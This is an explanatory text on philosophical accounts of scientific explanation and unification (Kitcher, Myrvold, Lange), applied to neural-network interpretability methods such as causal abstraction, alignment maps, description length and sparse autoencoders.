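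A better reply is to look beyond closed systems like the solar system. A hot cup of coffee and a lukewarm one will both be at room temperature tomorrow. We can derive tomorrow's temperature from today's, but temperatures alone don't let us derive today's from tomorrow's. If predictions about planets and coffee belong to one broad pattern, that pattern yields more conclusions than its reverse. The direction of explanation would then depend on what the world happens to be like, but a unificationist can accept that. It is less clear why the direction of explanation for coffee should also apply to planets. Kitcher would need a rule about which derivations belong to the same pattern, and his incomplete account of stringency doesn't provide one.

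One could also argue that explanations by future events are too fragile, but this argument assumes the sort of causal asymmetry that Kitcher set out to derive. If a passing star disturbs the planets in 2050, the supposed explanation of today's positions by those in 2100 will fail, even though today's positions will be unchanged. This seems to be a real difference between explaining by earlier events and explaining by later ones, but it depends on the assumption that the star changes only the later positions.

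### Decoding a network's input from its activations

Barnes's problem has a close counterpart in the three-unit network. We can calculate the first two activations, h₁ and h₂, from the input x, and we can also calculate the input from those activations, as x = h₁ − h₂. For example, activations of 0 and 2 yield an input of −2. Both derivations are always correct, but the input produces the activations, not the reverse.

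Researchers do something similar with language models when they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. Suppose one latent is active on French text and almost never otherwise. Then we can predict from the text whether the latent is active, and from the latent whether the text is French, with about the same reliability. If all we have is a list of texts and activations, we can't determine from the number and reliability of the derivations whether the text explains the activation or the activation explains the text.

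Kitcher would look at the rest of the network. Each layer's activations follow from the previous layer's activations and the weights, and this one pattern covers every layer and every input. Deriving earlier activations from later ones often fails because networks discard information. In the three-unit network, an output y of 2 could have come from an input x of 2 or −2, so we can't derive x from y. The forward pattern therefore yields more conclusions, so Kitcher gets the right direction for much the same reason as with the coffee.

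His theory can also deal with the idle third unit, provided that K includes the weights. The formula y = h₂ + h₃ fits the recorded activations exactly as well as y = h₁ + h₂. But the general pattern for calculating a layer from its weights gives y = h₁ + h₂ + 0·h₃, and we can drop the last term just as Kitcher drops "hexable".

These arguments depend on the forward pattern covering more cases than its reverse. But engineers have built reversible networks, in which one can calculate each layer's activations exactly from the next layer's, so every forward calculation between layers has an exact counterpart in reverse. This raises the same problem as Barnes's example, except that here we can open the system and change it.

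If we switch off the French latent while the model is reading a French text, the text is still French, though the model's later activations and output may change. If we replace the text with an English one, the latent becomes inactive. The same two experiments would settle the direction of explanation in a reversible network, where the two patterns are otherwise tied. A unificationist could add the results to K and require the best system to derive them too. The backward pattern would then fail because it would wrongly imply that switching off the latent had changed the text. Kitcher's account would then give the right direction, but only with the help of causal tests. Philosophers disagree about whether such tests should come before unification or be part of it.

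## Spurious unification: explanations that would fit any network

If an explanation is better the more conclusions it draws from fewer patterns, the best pattern might seem to be one that yields every conclusion. In his 1981 article, Kitcher considered a pattern of this kind:

1. God wants it to be the case that α.
2. Whatever God wants to be the case is the case.
3. Therefore, α.

It is easy to derive a fact from a premise that already contains it. The simplest pattern that does so is "α, therefore α", where α can be any accepted sentence, so this one pattern covers the tides, the price of bread and the colour of a rose. Kitcher called this sort of unification spurious.

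Kitcher himself argued that his theory does not exclude these patterns, although neither is at all stringent. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) goes through his argument. We can list the conclusions of any good pattern, such as origin-and-development, and then add to "α, therefore α" the filling instruction that α must be a sentence on the list. The new pattern yields the same conclusions as the old one and is at least as stringent, because it allows no more arguments. If we replace every pattern in the explanatory store this way, the result is just as unified, but every fact explains itself.

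Kitcher answered with a further test, which loosens a pattern's filling instructions until they require only that each blank gets an expression of the right grammatical type. If the loosened pattern would let us derive any sentence, the original pattern unifies only spuriously. Kitcher reasoned that the non-logical words in such a pattern are "idling", since they don't limit what can fill the blanks. The pattern about God fails the test, but the induction-head pattern passes because its conclusion is always about a model's top prediction.

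Gijsbers points out that a pattern fails this test exactly when its last line is a bare blank. Some good explanations therefore fail. If someone asks why a rose is red, we might answer that John planted it and that John plants only red roses. This has the form "α; if α then β; therefore β", which ends in a bare blank. Some bad explanations also pass. "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon" passes because, however much we loosen the instructions, we can't use it to derive anything about roses. The pattern about God would also pass if we restricted it to God's wishes about what is bigger than the moon.

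Kitcher's test refers only to grammatical form, so it isn't circular, but this also makes it easy to evade. One could say instead that a pattern is spurious if its words contribute nothing to the explanation, but that would be circular for a unificationist, whose theory is supposed to define what counts as contributing. One could also require evidence for the premises that doesn't come from the conclusion. The rose example would fail this requirement, since presumably our only evidence that God wants the rose to be red is that it is red. This requirement isn't circular, but it makes explanation depend on what evidence people happen to have, which was the objection to Friedman's theory.

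A better option is to penalize premises. Gijsbers describes a theory by Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert in which adding a basic hypothesis reduces unification and deriving an observed fact increases it. Complex hypotheses reduce it more than simple ones, and adding any new hypothesis reduces it by more than deriving one fact increases it. "God wants this rose to be red" reduces unification overall, because we need a separate hypothesis of this kind for each fact. "α, therefore α" doesn't increase unification, because the fact is still among the premises. Schurz and Lambert don't give exact values, but the idea is close to a two-part code.

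### Three claims that fit almost any network

Some common explanations of what neural networks do have the same fault as the pattern about God. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and someone explains this by saying that the model predicts the next token. The explanation would have been equally good if the model had answered "Lyon". It excludes some kinds of machine, such as one that outputs a whole paragraph at once, but it doesn't exclude any particular answer. A more stringent claim would be that the model's probabilities match the frequencies of tokens in a stated body of text, to within a stated number of bits per token. That could easily be false, for example if developers had later trained the model to refuse certain requests.

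The claim that a network minimises its loss is true of every network if we can choose the loss afterwards. For a network that computes some function f, we can define the loss as the squared difference between the output and f, which is always zero. If we fix the loss and the training data beforehand, the claim implies that no change to the weights would lower the loss. This is probably false of most large models, because developers stop training them before the loss has stopped falling. Even where the claim is true, we learn little from it about the network's mechanisms. In the three-unit network, for example, we can change the idle unit's input weight freely without affecting the loss. A stricter version would predict which parts appear, for example that models develop induction heads when trained on ordinary text but not on the same text with its words shuffled.

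Whether *it learned a feature for X* is a more specific explanation depends on what counts as having a feature. Suppose a network has a feature for X if some function of its activations determines whether X is true of the input. Then the three-unit network has a feature for every property of its input, because x = h₁ − h₂. These properties include whether x lies between 1 and 2 and whether its third decimal digit is 7. The same is true of any network in which different inputs always produce different activations.

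A stringent version would specify a direction in activation space and the effect of changing the activations along it. One such claim is that adding a certain vector to the activations makes the model continue English texts in French at least nine times out of ten. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this kind of causal test doesn't exclude spurious features if researchers can use any function they like to find them.

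### Causal abstraction and alignment maps

Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it for causal models in general, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. In this method, an algorithm is a set of variables and rules for calculating each one from earlier ones. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, roughly, we can match its variables to parts of the network so that changing a part has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable.

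One task that Sutter and colleagues use has four inputs. The answer is "yes" if the statements x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ are both true or both false, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm for this task stores whether x₁ = x₂ in a variable L and whether x₃ = x₄ in a variable R, then checks whether L and R agree.

A network may not keep L in any single unit. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that turns the activations of a layer into an equally long list of new numbers. They assign some of these numbers to L and others to R. A test of L has five steps:

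1. Run the network on a base input in which x₁ = x₂ but x₃ ≠ x₄, so that L is true and R is false.
2. Run it on a source input in which x₁ ≠ x₂, so that L is false.
3. Apply φ to both sets of activations, and replace the base input's numbers for L with those of the source input.
4. Use the inverse of φ to turn the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network on them.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer, which is now "yes" because L and R are both false.

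The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. In a method called distributed alignment search, researchers train φ to maximize the IIA. They normally use a linear map, φ(h) = Wh, where W is an orthogonal matrix, which can only rotate or reflect the activations. This choice follows the common hypothesis that networks encode information linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

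Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it without a tie.
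- The network is deep and wide enough to match the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally test.

The proof, in outline, relies on every input having its own activations, which lets φ map them to a list in which each number alone identifies the input. A swap then mixes numbers from two inputs, giving a list that no ordinary input produces. We can still choose which activations this list corresponds to, so we work out what the algorithm would answer and choose unused activations that make the network give that answer. Some are always left, because there are uncountably many suitable activations and only countably many swaps.

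This resembles the trick with self-explaining facts. An alignment map specifies what can stand for each variable, much as filling instructions specify what can replace each letter. The proof includes the algorithm's answers in the map, as the trick includes the list of conclusions in the filling instructions.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers (the usual type of language model) with random weights meet the second assumption with probability one, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail, because a model with a large vocabulary may be unable to produce some tokens, but this seems rare. A more important limitation is that the theorem only establishes that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn one from limited data.

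### Perfect scores on random networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn such maps. They first trained a small network with three layers of 16 units to solve the equality task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the IIA for L and R was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network stores these variables. With non-linear maps, which were themselves small reversible networks, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map reached an IIA above 80% even on a network with random weights.

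Non-linear maps didn't succeed with every algorithm. For one that copied x₁ and then computed the answer in a single step, IIA stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small to do better. So a flexible map may not fit every algorithm in practice, even if a larger one would.

The second task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, for whether the giver was the first or second person named. Sutter and colleagues tested it on four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. Only the two larger models had learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The maps did somewhat worse on the fully trained versions of the two smaller models.

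These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They are possible because IIA counts only runs in which the map has altered the activations, so the map can provide an ability that the network lacks. A model with random weights can't identify who is receiving the mango, even when its IIA is perfect.

The results for the largest model at different stages of training are more informative. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy. Training seems to make the variable easier to find, but this is visible only in how complex the map has to be.

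### Restricting the map or testing it on new inputs

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues suggest for features we have reason to think are linear. This excludes the map in their proof, but it also assumes part of what researchers want to find out, which is how networks encode information. There is some evidence against the assumption, including a finding that recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly. Linear maps can also be too flexible. In some cases their IIA was higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests the maps had learned part of the task.

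A stricter rule would be to fix the map before looking at the network, for example by predicting that unit 5 will hold L. A successful prediction like that would be impressive, but many correct explanations would fail this rule because nobody can guess the right combination of units in advance.

It is more practical to fit the map on some inputs and then test it on others. In the experiments on Pythia, the maps worked on new sentences, so they were not just lists of answers. But when the new sentences also had new names, the IIA was low. Requiring a map to generalise therefore constrains it, but someone has to decide what to change between training and testing. The explanation can help with that choice. The algorithm treats all names alike, so a map that works only for certain names is not good evidence for it.

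### Charging for the map

We can also count the map as part of the explanation and add its length to the total. Sutter and colleagues mention that minimum description length was used earlier for probes, which raised a similar problem because a complex probe can memorise the property it is supposed to detect. An invented example shows how much difference including the map's length can make.

Suppose we test the equality algorithm on a trained network and on a random one, with 10,000 swaps each. On the trained network, a linear map of 16 activations has an IIA of 98%. On the random network, linear maps do no better than chance, but a non-linear map with 5,000 parameters has an IIA of 100%. Going by IIA alone, the algorithm explains the random network better than the trained one.

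We can now count the bits it takes to state each explanation and correct its mistakes. The count has to include the map, since without it nobody could tell which activations stand for L and R. A 16-by-16 orthogonal matrix has 120 free parameters. We assume that each parameter takes 8 bits and the algorithm takes 50. With the enumerative code used earlier for binary strings, encoding the 2% of wrong predictions takes 13 + 10,000 × H(0.02) = 1,428 bits.

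| | Trained network, linear map | Random network, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 98% | 100% |
| Algorithm | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Map | 960 bits | 40,000 bits |
| Errors | 1,428 bits | 13 bits |
| Total | 2,438 bits | 40,063 bits |

If about half of the outputs are "yes", listing all 10,000 of them without any explanation takes 10,000 bits. The explanation of the trained network saves about three quarters of that, while the explanation of the random network is four times as long as the list. This reverses the verdict, and the reversal doesn't depend much on the choice of 8 bits per parameter. Even with 2 bits, the explanation of the random network would take 10,063 bits, still more than the list.

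The result depends on the number of swaps. With a million swaps and the same error rates, the totals would be about 142,000 bits for the trained network and 40,000 for the random one. The non-linear map has probably learned to compare the inputs itself, which takes far fewer bits than storing a million separate answers. Counting the map's bits rules out long lists of answers, but not a map that solves the task.

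A comparison with random networks can detect such a map. If an equally short map works equally well on a random network, the result is weak evidence about what the trained network has learned. Researchers also train sparse autoencoders on random networks for this reason. The two conditions combine well, since we can measure how much shorter the map can be for the trained network than for the random one. But if several algorithms need similar maps, the comparison doesn't show which one the trained network uses.

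### Explanations that are hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a more general condition, based on the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary. If the rose had been white, we could have said just as easily that God wanted it to be white. They define a score for an explanation E:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability that E assigns to the data it was fitted to, and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if its score is at a local maximum, so that no small edit would raise it. If we use base-2 logarithms and measure k in bits, the score is the negative of the two-part description length. In the example above, the explanation of the trained network scores −2,438 and that of the random network scores −40,063.

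One problem is that a local maximum can be very low. Suppose our only explanation of the 10,000 outputs is that "yes" and "no" are equally likely. This scores roughly −10,000. Adding a few symbols would make it longer and probably no more accurate, because a fragment of an algorithm predicts nothing. So this nearly empty explanation may count as hard to vary, even though another explanation scores −2,438. Comparing the scores of whole explanations would be better than considering only small edits.

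The score also doesn't measure success on new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want their condition to catch explanations patched to fit awkward results, and they expect such patches to do worse on new data. But Acc(E) covers only the old data, and they treat success on new data as a separate virtue, fruitfulness. A map that works only for familiar names could therefore score well.

Finally, the score depends on what we include in E. If k(E) covers the algorithm but not the map, then under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, every algorithm for the task can have perfect accuracy. The shortest algorithm would then get the highest score, however the network does the task.

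## Bayesian scores for unification: Copernicus against Ptolemy

A two-part code measures how well an explanation fits the data as a whole. Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) isolates the part of this fit due to connections between facts. On his account, a hypothesis unifies two facts to the extent that assuming it makes each more informative about the other.

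Myrvold works in the Bayesian framework, which represents degrees of belief as probabilities. The prior probability of a hypothesis is someone's degree of belief in it before considering some piece of evidence, and the posterior probability is their degree of belief afterwards. Myrvold wanted to know whether unification gives us a reason to believe a theory, or only makes it more convenient or beautiful.

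### The backward loops of Mars

Seen from Earth, Mars takes about 1.88 years to go once around the sky. About every 2.14 years, when it is opposite the sun, it stops, moves backwards for a while and then moves forwards again.

In Ptolemy's system, Mars moves on a small circle (the epicycle) whose centre travels along a larger circle around the Earth. The speeds on the two circles are independent, so an astronomer could adjust them to give almost any interval between backward loops. In Copernicus's system, Mars only seems to move backwards, because the faster-moving Earth is overtaking it, so the interval can be calculated from the two planets' orbital periods. Mars takes 1.88 years to orbit the Sun, so it completes 0.532 of an orbit in the year the Earth takes to complete one. The Earth therefore gains 0.468 of an orbit each year and overtakes Mars every 1/0.468 years, or about every 2.14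 years.

Thomas Kuhn argued that the early choice between the two systems was a matter of taste. Both used more than thirty circles and were about equally accurate. Myrvold thinks this conclusion is premature, because counting circles ignores the connection between the two numbers.

He measures the information that two facts e₁ and e₂ carry about each other, given background knowledge b, as

I(e₁, e₂ | b) = log₂ [Pr(e₁ & e₂ | b) / (Pr(e₁ | b) · Pr(e₂ | b))]

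This is zero if the facts are independent and positive if either makes the other more probable. The degree to which a hypothesis h unifies them is the increase in this quantity when we add h to the background:

U(e₁, e₂; h | b) = I(e₁, e₂ | h & b) − I(e₁, e₂ | b)

The conjunction of two independent facts scores zero, because both facts are already certain given the conjunction, so neither can make the other more probable. Friedman needed his theory of atomic sentences to get a similar result for the three gas laws.

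### How the score enters the posterior

Myrvold shows that Bayes' theorem implies

log₂ [Pr(h | e₁ & e₂ & b) / Pr(h | b)] = log₂ [Pr(h | e₁ & b) / Pr(h | b)] + log₂ [Pr(h | e₂ & b) / Pr(h | b)] + U(e₁, e₂; h | b)

The left side is the total support for h, measured by how much the evidence multiplies its probability. The first two terms on the right are the support from each fact alone, and the third is the unification score. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning can therefore justify a preference for unifying theories without a special rule or an assumption that nature is simple.

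The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an astronomer knows roughly how Mars moves but has not measured its motion. She considers 100 values equally likely for its period and 100 equally likely for the interval between its loops. In the Ptolemaic system the two are independent, so the probability of the observed pair is 1 in 10,000. In the Copernican system the period determines the interval, so the probability is 1 in 100. Suppose also that she gives the Copernican system a prior probability of only 10%.

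| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of both facts | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernican | 10% | 1 in 100 | 91.7% |
| Ptolemaic, all versions | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 8.3% |
| Ptolemaic, with epicycles tied to the sun | 0.9% | 1 in 100 | 8.3% |

Neither fact alone supports either system, since each fact has a probability of 1 in 100 under both systems. All the support comes from U, which is 3.2 bits for the Copernican system and −3.4 bits for the Ptolemaic one. With the same data but a prior of 50%, the Copernican system would have a U of just under 1 bit, because its probability could at most double. The score therefore depends on the hypothesis's prior probability, but the difference between the two systems' scores is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, with either prior.

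The last row is a special case of the second. Ptolemy's actual system tied the epicycles to the sun by keeping the line from the centre of Mars's epicycle to Mars parallel to the line from the Earth to the sun. This strengthened system has the same unification score as the Copernican one. But nobody would have expected the epicycles to follow the sun before seeing the data, so the strengthened system's prior should be much lower than that of the Ptolemaic system in general. In this example it is 100 times lower, because only one interval in 100 fits the rule.

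A low enough prior for the Copernican system could still reverse the result. Ptolemy thought that if the Earth turned, clouds and thrown objects would be left behind, and someone who believed this could reasonably reject the Copernican system despite its score. Myrvold claims that such a person should still count the link between the two numbers in its favour.

Newton's law of gravitation is Myrvold's other example. Suppose a single force, proportional to some power λ of the distance r, pulls every planet towards the sun. Newton showed that the farthest point of a nearly circular orbit then advances by about p degrees per revolution, where

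p = 360 · (1/√(λ + 3) − 1)

The planets' orbits hardly shift, so λ must be close to −2. This implies Kepler's law that a planet's period grows as r^1.5. If the orbits advanced by 10 degrees per revolution, λ would be about −2.05 and periods would grow as r^1.53. If each planet had a separate force, an astronomer could not necessarily use the shift of one orbit to infer how the periods of different planets compare.

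In both examples the theory leaves some numbers open. If we fill in all of them, the theory entails both facts. Each fact then has probability 1 given the theory, so neither carries information about the other. Myrvold therefore compares the theories before they are fitted to the data.

Myrvold's score also depends on background knowledge. Roche and Sober criticised Friedman's theory for making whether one thing explains another depend on someone's evidence. This is less of a problem for Myrvold, because support is supposed to depend on evidence. But he is therefore answering a different question from Friedman, who asked what gives us understanding.

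### Common causes and coincidences

Marc Lange replied to Myrvold in 2004 that scientists value a different kind of unification, in which a theory explains several facts by something they have in common. Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, accepts that there are two kinds. He calls his own *mutual information unification* and the other *common origin unification*, and illustrates the difference with coins. Two lists of ten coin flips both read HHHTTHTHHT. There are three hypotheses:

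- H₁: someone flipped one fair coin ten times and reported the results twice.
- H₂: someone flipped two fair coins ten times each.
- H₃: someone flipped two fair coins ten times each, and the results happened to match.

Only H₁ gives the lists a common origin. But on both H₁ and H₃, anyone who has seen the first list can predict the second, so the matching lists raise the probability of both hypotheses by the same factor, 1,024 times the factor for H₂. H₃ remains implausible because its prior is 1/1,024 of H₂'s, so the evidence only makes it as probable as H₂.

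Lange's example was Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta. The rival hypothesis is that light isn't quantised but by coincidence behaves as if it were. Both hypotheses connect the same phenomena, but according to Lange, Einstein took them to support the quantum hypothesis more strongly. Myrvold replies that this confuses how much the evidence adds to a hypothesis's credibility with how credible the hypothesis is overall. If the coincidence hypothesis was very improbable to begin with, the evidence can support it as much as it supports the quantum hypothesis and still leave it hard to believe.

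Myrvold's score also has a problem in the other direction. According to Yuichiro Kitajima's *整合度の観点からみた統合* ("Unification from the viewpoint of coherence"), Lange pointed out that the score is negative when h is a common-cause explanation of the two facts. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. Each of two symptoms occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others, and within each group the symptoms are independent. Either symptom alone raises the probability of the disease from 10% to 50%, which is 2.32 bits of support. Together they raise it to 90%, which is 3.17 bits. The unification score is the joint support minus the sum of the two separate supports, or 3.17 − 4.64 = −1.47 bits.

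The score is negative because the symptoms are informative about each other only when we don't know whether the patient has the disease. Myrvold's second measure, which compares h with its negation instead of the background, gives zero here because the symptoms are independent both with and without the disease. Neither result is what we would expect for a textbook case of a common cause.

Myrvold answers by distinguishing two hypotheses. Given the hypothesis that this patient has the disease, the symptoms are independent. If the hypothesis is instead that there is a disease that causes both symptoms, we expect them to occur together in many patients, and the hypothesis has a positive score if they do. The same distinction applies to neural networks. Two behaviours may be independent given that a circuit is active on a particular input, but if some circuit produces both, we expect them to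 be correlated.

Jonah Schupbach defends the Bayesian approach in *On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification* (2005). He proves that Myrvold's account and a similar one by Timothy McGrew require the same underlying inequality. He then argues that five apparent counterexamples help distinguish unification from other concepts and don't refute the account. Myrvold credits him and Lange with stressing that neither kind of unification implies the other.

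In Myrvold's view, only mutual information unification adds support in its own right. A common origin adds support only if it makes the facts more informative about each other. He also denies that we should always give common origins higher priors. Suppose a patient has two symptoms. One disease that causes both symptoms affects 1 person in 1,000. Two unrelated diseases that each cause one symptom affect 1 person in 20 each, so 1 person in 400 has both of them. If the symptoms are equally likely either way, the patient is more likely to have the two unrelated diseases than the single one.

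Myrvold allows that judging explanations may be a useful shortcut for people who find probabilities difficult, and that a common origin can deepen our understanding. *Unification and Surprise* (Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, 2025) argues that his analysis takes too narrow a view of evidence. But even if Myrvold is right about evidence, Lange has identified something the score leaves out. H₁ and H₃ have the same score, but only H₁ explains why the lists match.

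### Descriptiveness, co-explanation, power and unification

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, use a similar idea to account for the way people judge explanations. They split the log-probability of the data x = x₁, …, xₙ under an explanation E into two parts:

- *Descriptiveness*, Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | E), measures how well E predicts each fact separately.
- *Co-explanation*, log [p(x | E) / Πᵢ p(xᵢ | E)], measures how much better E predicts the facts together than it would if they were independent.

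For two facts, co-explanation is the first term in Myrvold's formula for U. The second term is the same for every hypothesis, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The posterior also depends on the prior, which simplicity affects.

Each part has a counterpart that we can calculate without any data. *Power* is the descriptiveness we should expect if E is true, and *unification* is the co-explanation we should expect if E is true:

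Unification(E) = 𝔼_E { log [p(x | E) / Πᵢ p(xᵢ | E)] }

The subscript means that the average uses the probabilities that E itself assigns to the possible data.

Suppose we want to explain when a chat model apologises and when it refuses a request. According to E, it does each in half of its replies, and in 90% of replies it does both or neither.

| Reply | Probability under E | Probability if independent | Co-explanation |
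|---|---|---|---|
| Apology and refusal | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.85 bits |
| Apology only | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 bits |
| Refusal only | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 bits |
| Neither | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.85 bits |

If the model apologises and refuses, co-explanation is log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits. Unification is the average over all four rows, 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits.

A high unification score is not evidence that an explanation is true. If E implied that apologies and refusals always agree, it would score a full bit regardless of how the model behaved. Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that unification can be a vice as well as a virtue. They suggest that conspiracy theorists may value co-explanation too highly relative to simplicity, since a conspiracy theory connects everything through elaborate hidden links.

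Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt all four quantities as virtues of explanations of neural networks, and find that researchers often neglect co-explanation and unification. Their formula for unification averages over data drawn from the set of possible observations, but they describe the corresponding average for precision (the sum of power and unification) as conditional on the explanation being true. These two kinds of average can differ greatly. If the model in fact apologised and refused independently, each half of the time, all four rows of the table would be equally common, and the average score of E would be 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 2.32, or about −0.74 bits, instead of 0.53. An average over actual replies would be a useful test of E, but it would depend on the data, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi classify unification as a virtue that an explanation has independently of the data.

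Both versions also depend on how we describe the facts. Instead of recording apologies and refusals, we could record apologies and whether the two behaviours agree. "The model apologised and refused" is logically equivalent to "the model apologised, and the two behaviours agreed". Under E, the probabilities of these two facts are 0.5 and 0.9, and the probability of both is 0.45, which is exactly their product. Co-explanation therefore falls from 0.85 bits to zero and descriptiveness rises from −2 bits to −1.15, while their total stays the same.

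Wojtowicz and DeDeo note the same effect in a medical example, where doctors could record a patient's temperature minus their blood oxygen instead of recording each separately. Kit Patrick objects to this sort of dependence in *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue*. He argues that if unification contributes to a theory's support, any theory must unify logically equivalent bodies of evidence equally well, and that this requirement undermines the leading Bayesian accounts. Myrvold can reply that his score applies to a set of facts, not to their conjunction, so a different set may have a different score. This reply is consistent, but researchers must still choose the set. In a network, they could describe the same activations by units or by the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and the choice could move bits between descriptiveness and co-explanation.

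The scores have another odd consequence for networks. If an explanation specifies all of a network's weights, and the network doesn't choose its outputs at random, then each output has probability 1 given its input. Co-explanation is therefore zero, as it was for a fully specified model of the planets. An explanation can have positive co-explanation only if it leaves some of the outputs uncertain.

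### A shared circuit and a bare correlation

Suppose a researcher proposes that a single circuit produces both the chat model's apologies and its refusals, with the probabilities in the table. A colleague says only that half of the replies contain an apology, half contain a refusal, and 90% contain both or neither. The two accounts assign the same probability to every possible reply, so they have the same scores for descriptiveness, co-explanation, power and unification. Yet only the first includes any reason why apologies and refusals go together.

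We can't appeal to priors here, as Myrvold does with coincidences. H₃ had a low prior because it included an extra, improbable claim about two separate coins. The bare correlation adds nothing to the researcher's circuit account, which entails it, so it must be at least as probable as that account, both before and after any evidence. It is also shorter, so description length won't favour the circuit either. The circuit may still be a good explanation, since we often prefer an informative claim to a safer one, but neither the unification score nor the posterior probability gives us a reason to prefer it.

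An ablation could give us one, as in the earlier example of capital letters and new paragraphs. Suppose the researcher has found weights that produce the apologies, and that ablating them has a 95% chance of changing the refusals if the circuit is shared and a 5% chance if it is not. A change in the refusals would then favour the shared circuit over separate ones by log₂(0.95/0.05), or about 4.2 bits. The bare correlation doesn't predict either result, because it is only about replies from the intact model.

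In this example, the extra bits count towards descriptiveness. The ablation result is a new fact that the shared circuit predicts well by itself, and the co-explanation of the original replies is still 0.85 bits or −2.32 bits each. Causal evidence can therefore affect the scores if someone collects it, but a high unification score is not a substitute for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately require a valid explanation to trace a continuous chain of causes through the network instead of reporting statistical correlations, so the bare correlation is not a valid explanation, whatever its unification score.

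## The description length of a sparse dictionary: handwritten digits and GPT-2

The usual loss for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) favours having few latents active at once (a low L0). Following earlier work on sparse coding, Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that researchers should instead choose the SAE that gives the shortest description of the activations, measured in bits. A low L0 helps keep the description short, but the SAE with the lowest L0 does not always give the shortest description.

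### The autoencoder as a code

They imagine someone who wants to send a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the latent values for each token, and the friend uses both to rebuild the activations. The researcher sets a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for how much worse the network predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. Of the SAEs within this tolerance, the best is the one with the shortest total message.

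Suppose that L0 latents out of D are active on an average token, and that each active value takes B bits. The sender has to say which latents are active and what values they have, so the message for one token takes at most about

DL ≲ L0(B + log₂ D)

bits. To reach the same error with a lower L0, an SAE usually needs a larger dictionary, so one factor falls as the other rises. The formula is only an upper bound, partly because the sender could save bits by giving common latents shorter names. It also leaves out the decoder. The decoder's length doesn't depend on the number of tokens, so Ayonrinde and colleagues expect the latents to make up almost all of a long message.

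A short message could still be unreadable, so the paper also requires independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together must be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. If the latents for "big" and "blue" are active, for example, the activation should mean "big and blue". Otherwise a reader would have to learn what the combinations mean, and a dictionary of 25,000 latents has more than 300 million pairs. A decoder that adds up dictionary entries meets the requirement, and so does one that arranges the entries in trees, but an arbitrary non-linear decoder doesn't.

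Ayonrinde and colleagues say that independent additivity also lets researchers understand the effect of changing one latent without considering the others. This is true of the rebuilt activations, but not always of the network's later layers, which aren't linear. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1). Raising z₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect on this unit if z₂ is 0, but turns it on if z₂ is 1.

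They also take the requirement to imply that the length of the message is the sum of the lengths for the separate latents, as if the sender encoded each latent without looking at the rest. This is a further assumption, because people understand "thunder" and "lightning" separately and still use one to predict the other.

### Strokes, fragments and whole digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their method on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The SAEs compressed the images themselves, so there was no other network to explain. The researchers trained SAEs with various dictionary sizes and values of L0, and compared those that reached the same mean squared error on test images, about 0.015. They rounded the active values to about 5 bits each, which barely changed the error, and then added up the entropies of the latents. The results fell into three groups:

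- With many active latents and a small dictionary, most of the bits went on the values. The latents were dots or small fragments that could belong to many digits.
- With few active latents and a large dictionary, many more bits went on saying which latents were active. The latents looked like whole digits from the dataset.
- The message was shortest in between. There the latents looked like pen strokes, and each could be part of several digits.

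Minimising L0 alone would have produced near-copies of whole digits. The strokes are closer to what a unificationist would want, since a few of them account for many images. But the evidence for this is a sample of pictures of latents from one simple dataset, and the experiment didn't measure how well people understood them.

The count of bits didn't include the decoder, so memorising the training images could have given a very short description of each. If the dictionary had one entry for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images, the sender could describe any of them in 21 bits, using 16 to name the entry and 5 for its value. This wouldn't work on the test images, because a new digit rarely matches an old one closely enough. Measuring the error on new data therefore largely made up for leaving the dictionary out of the count.

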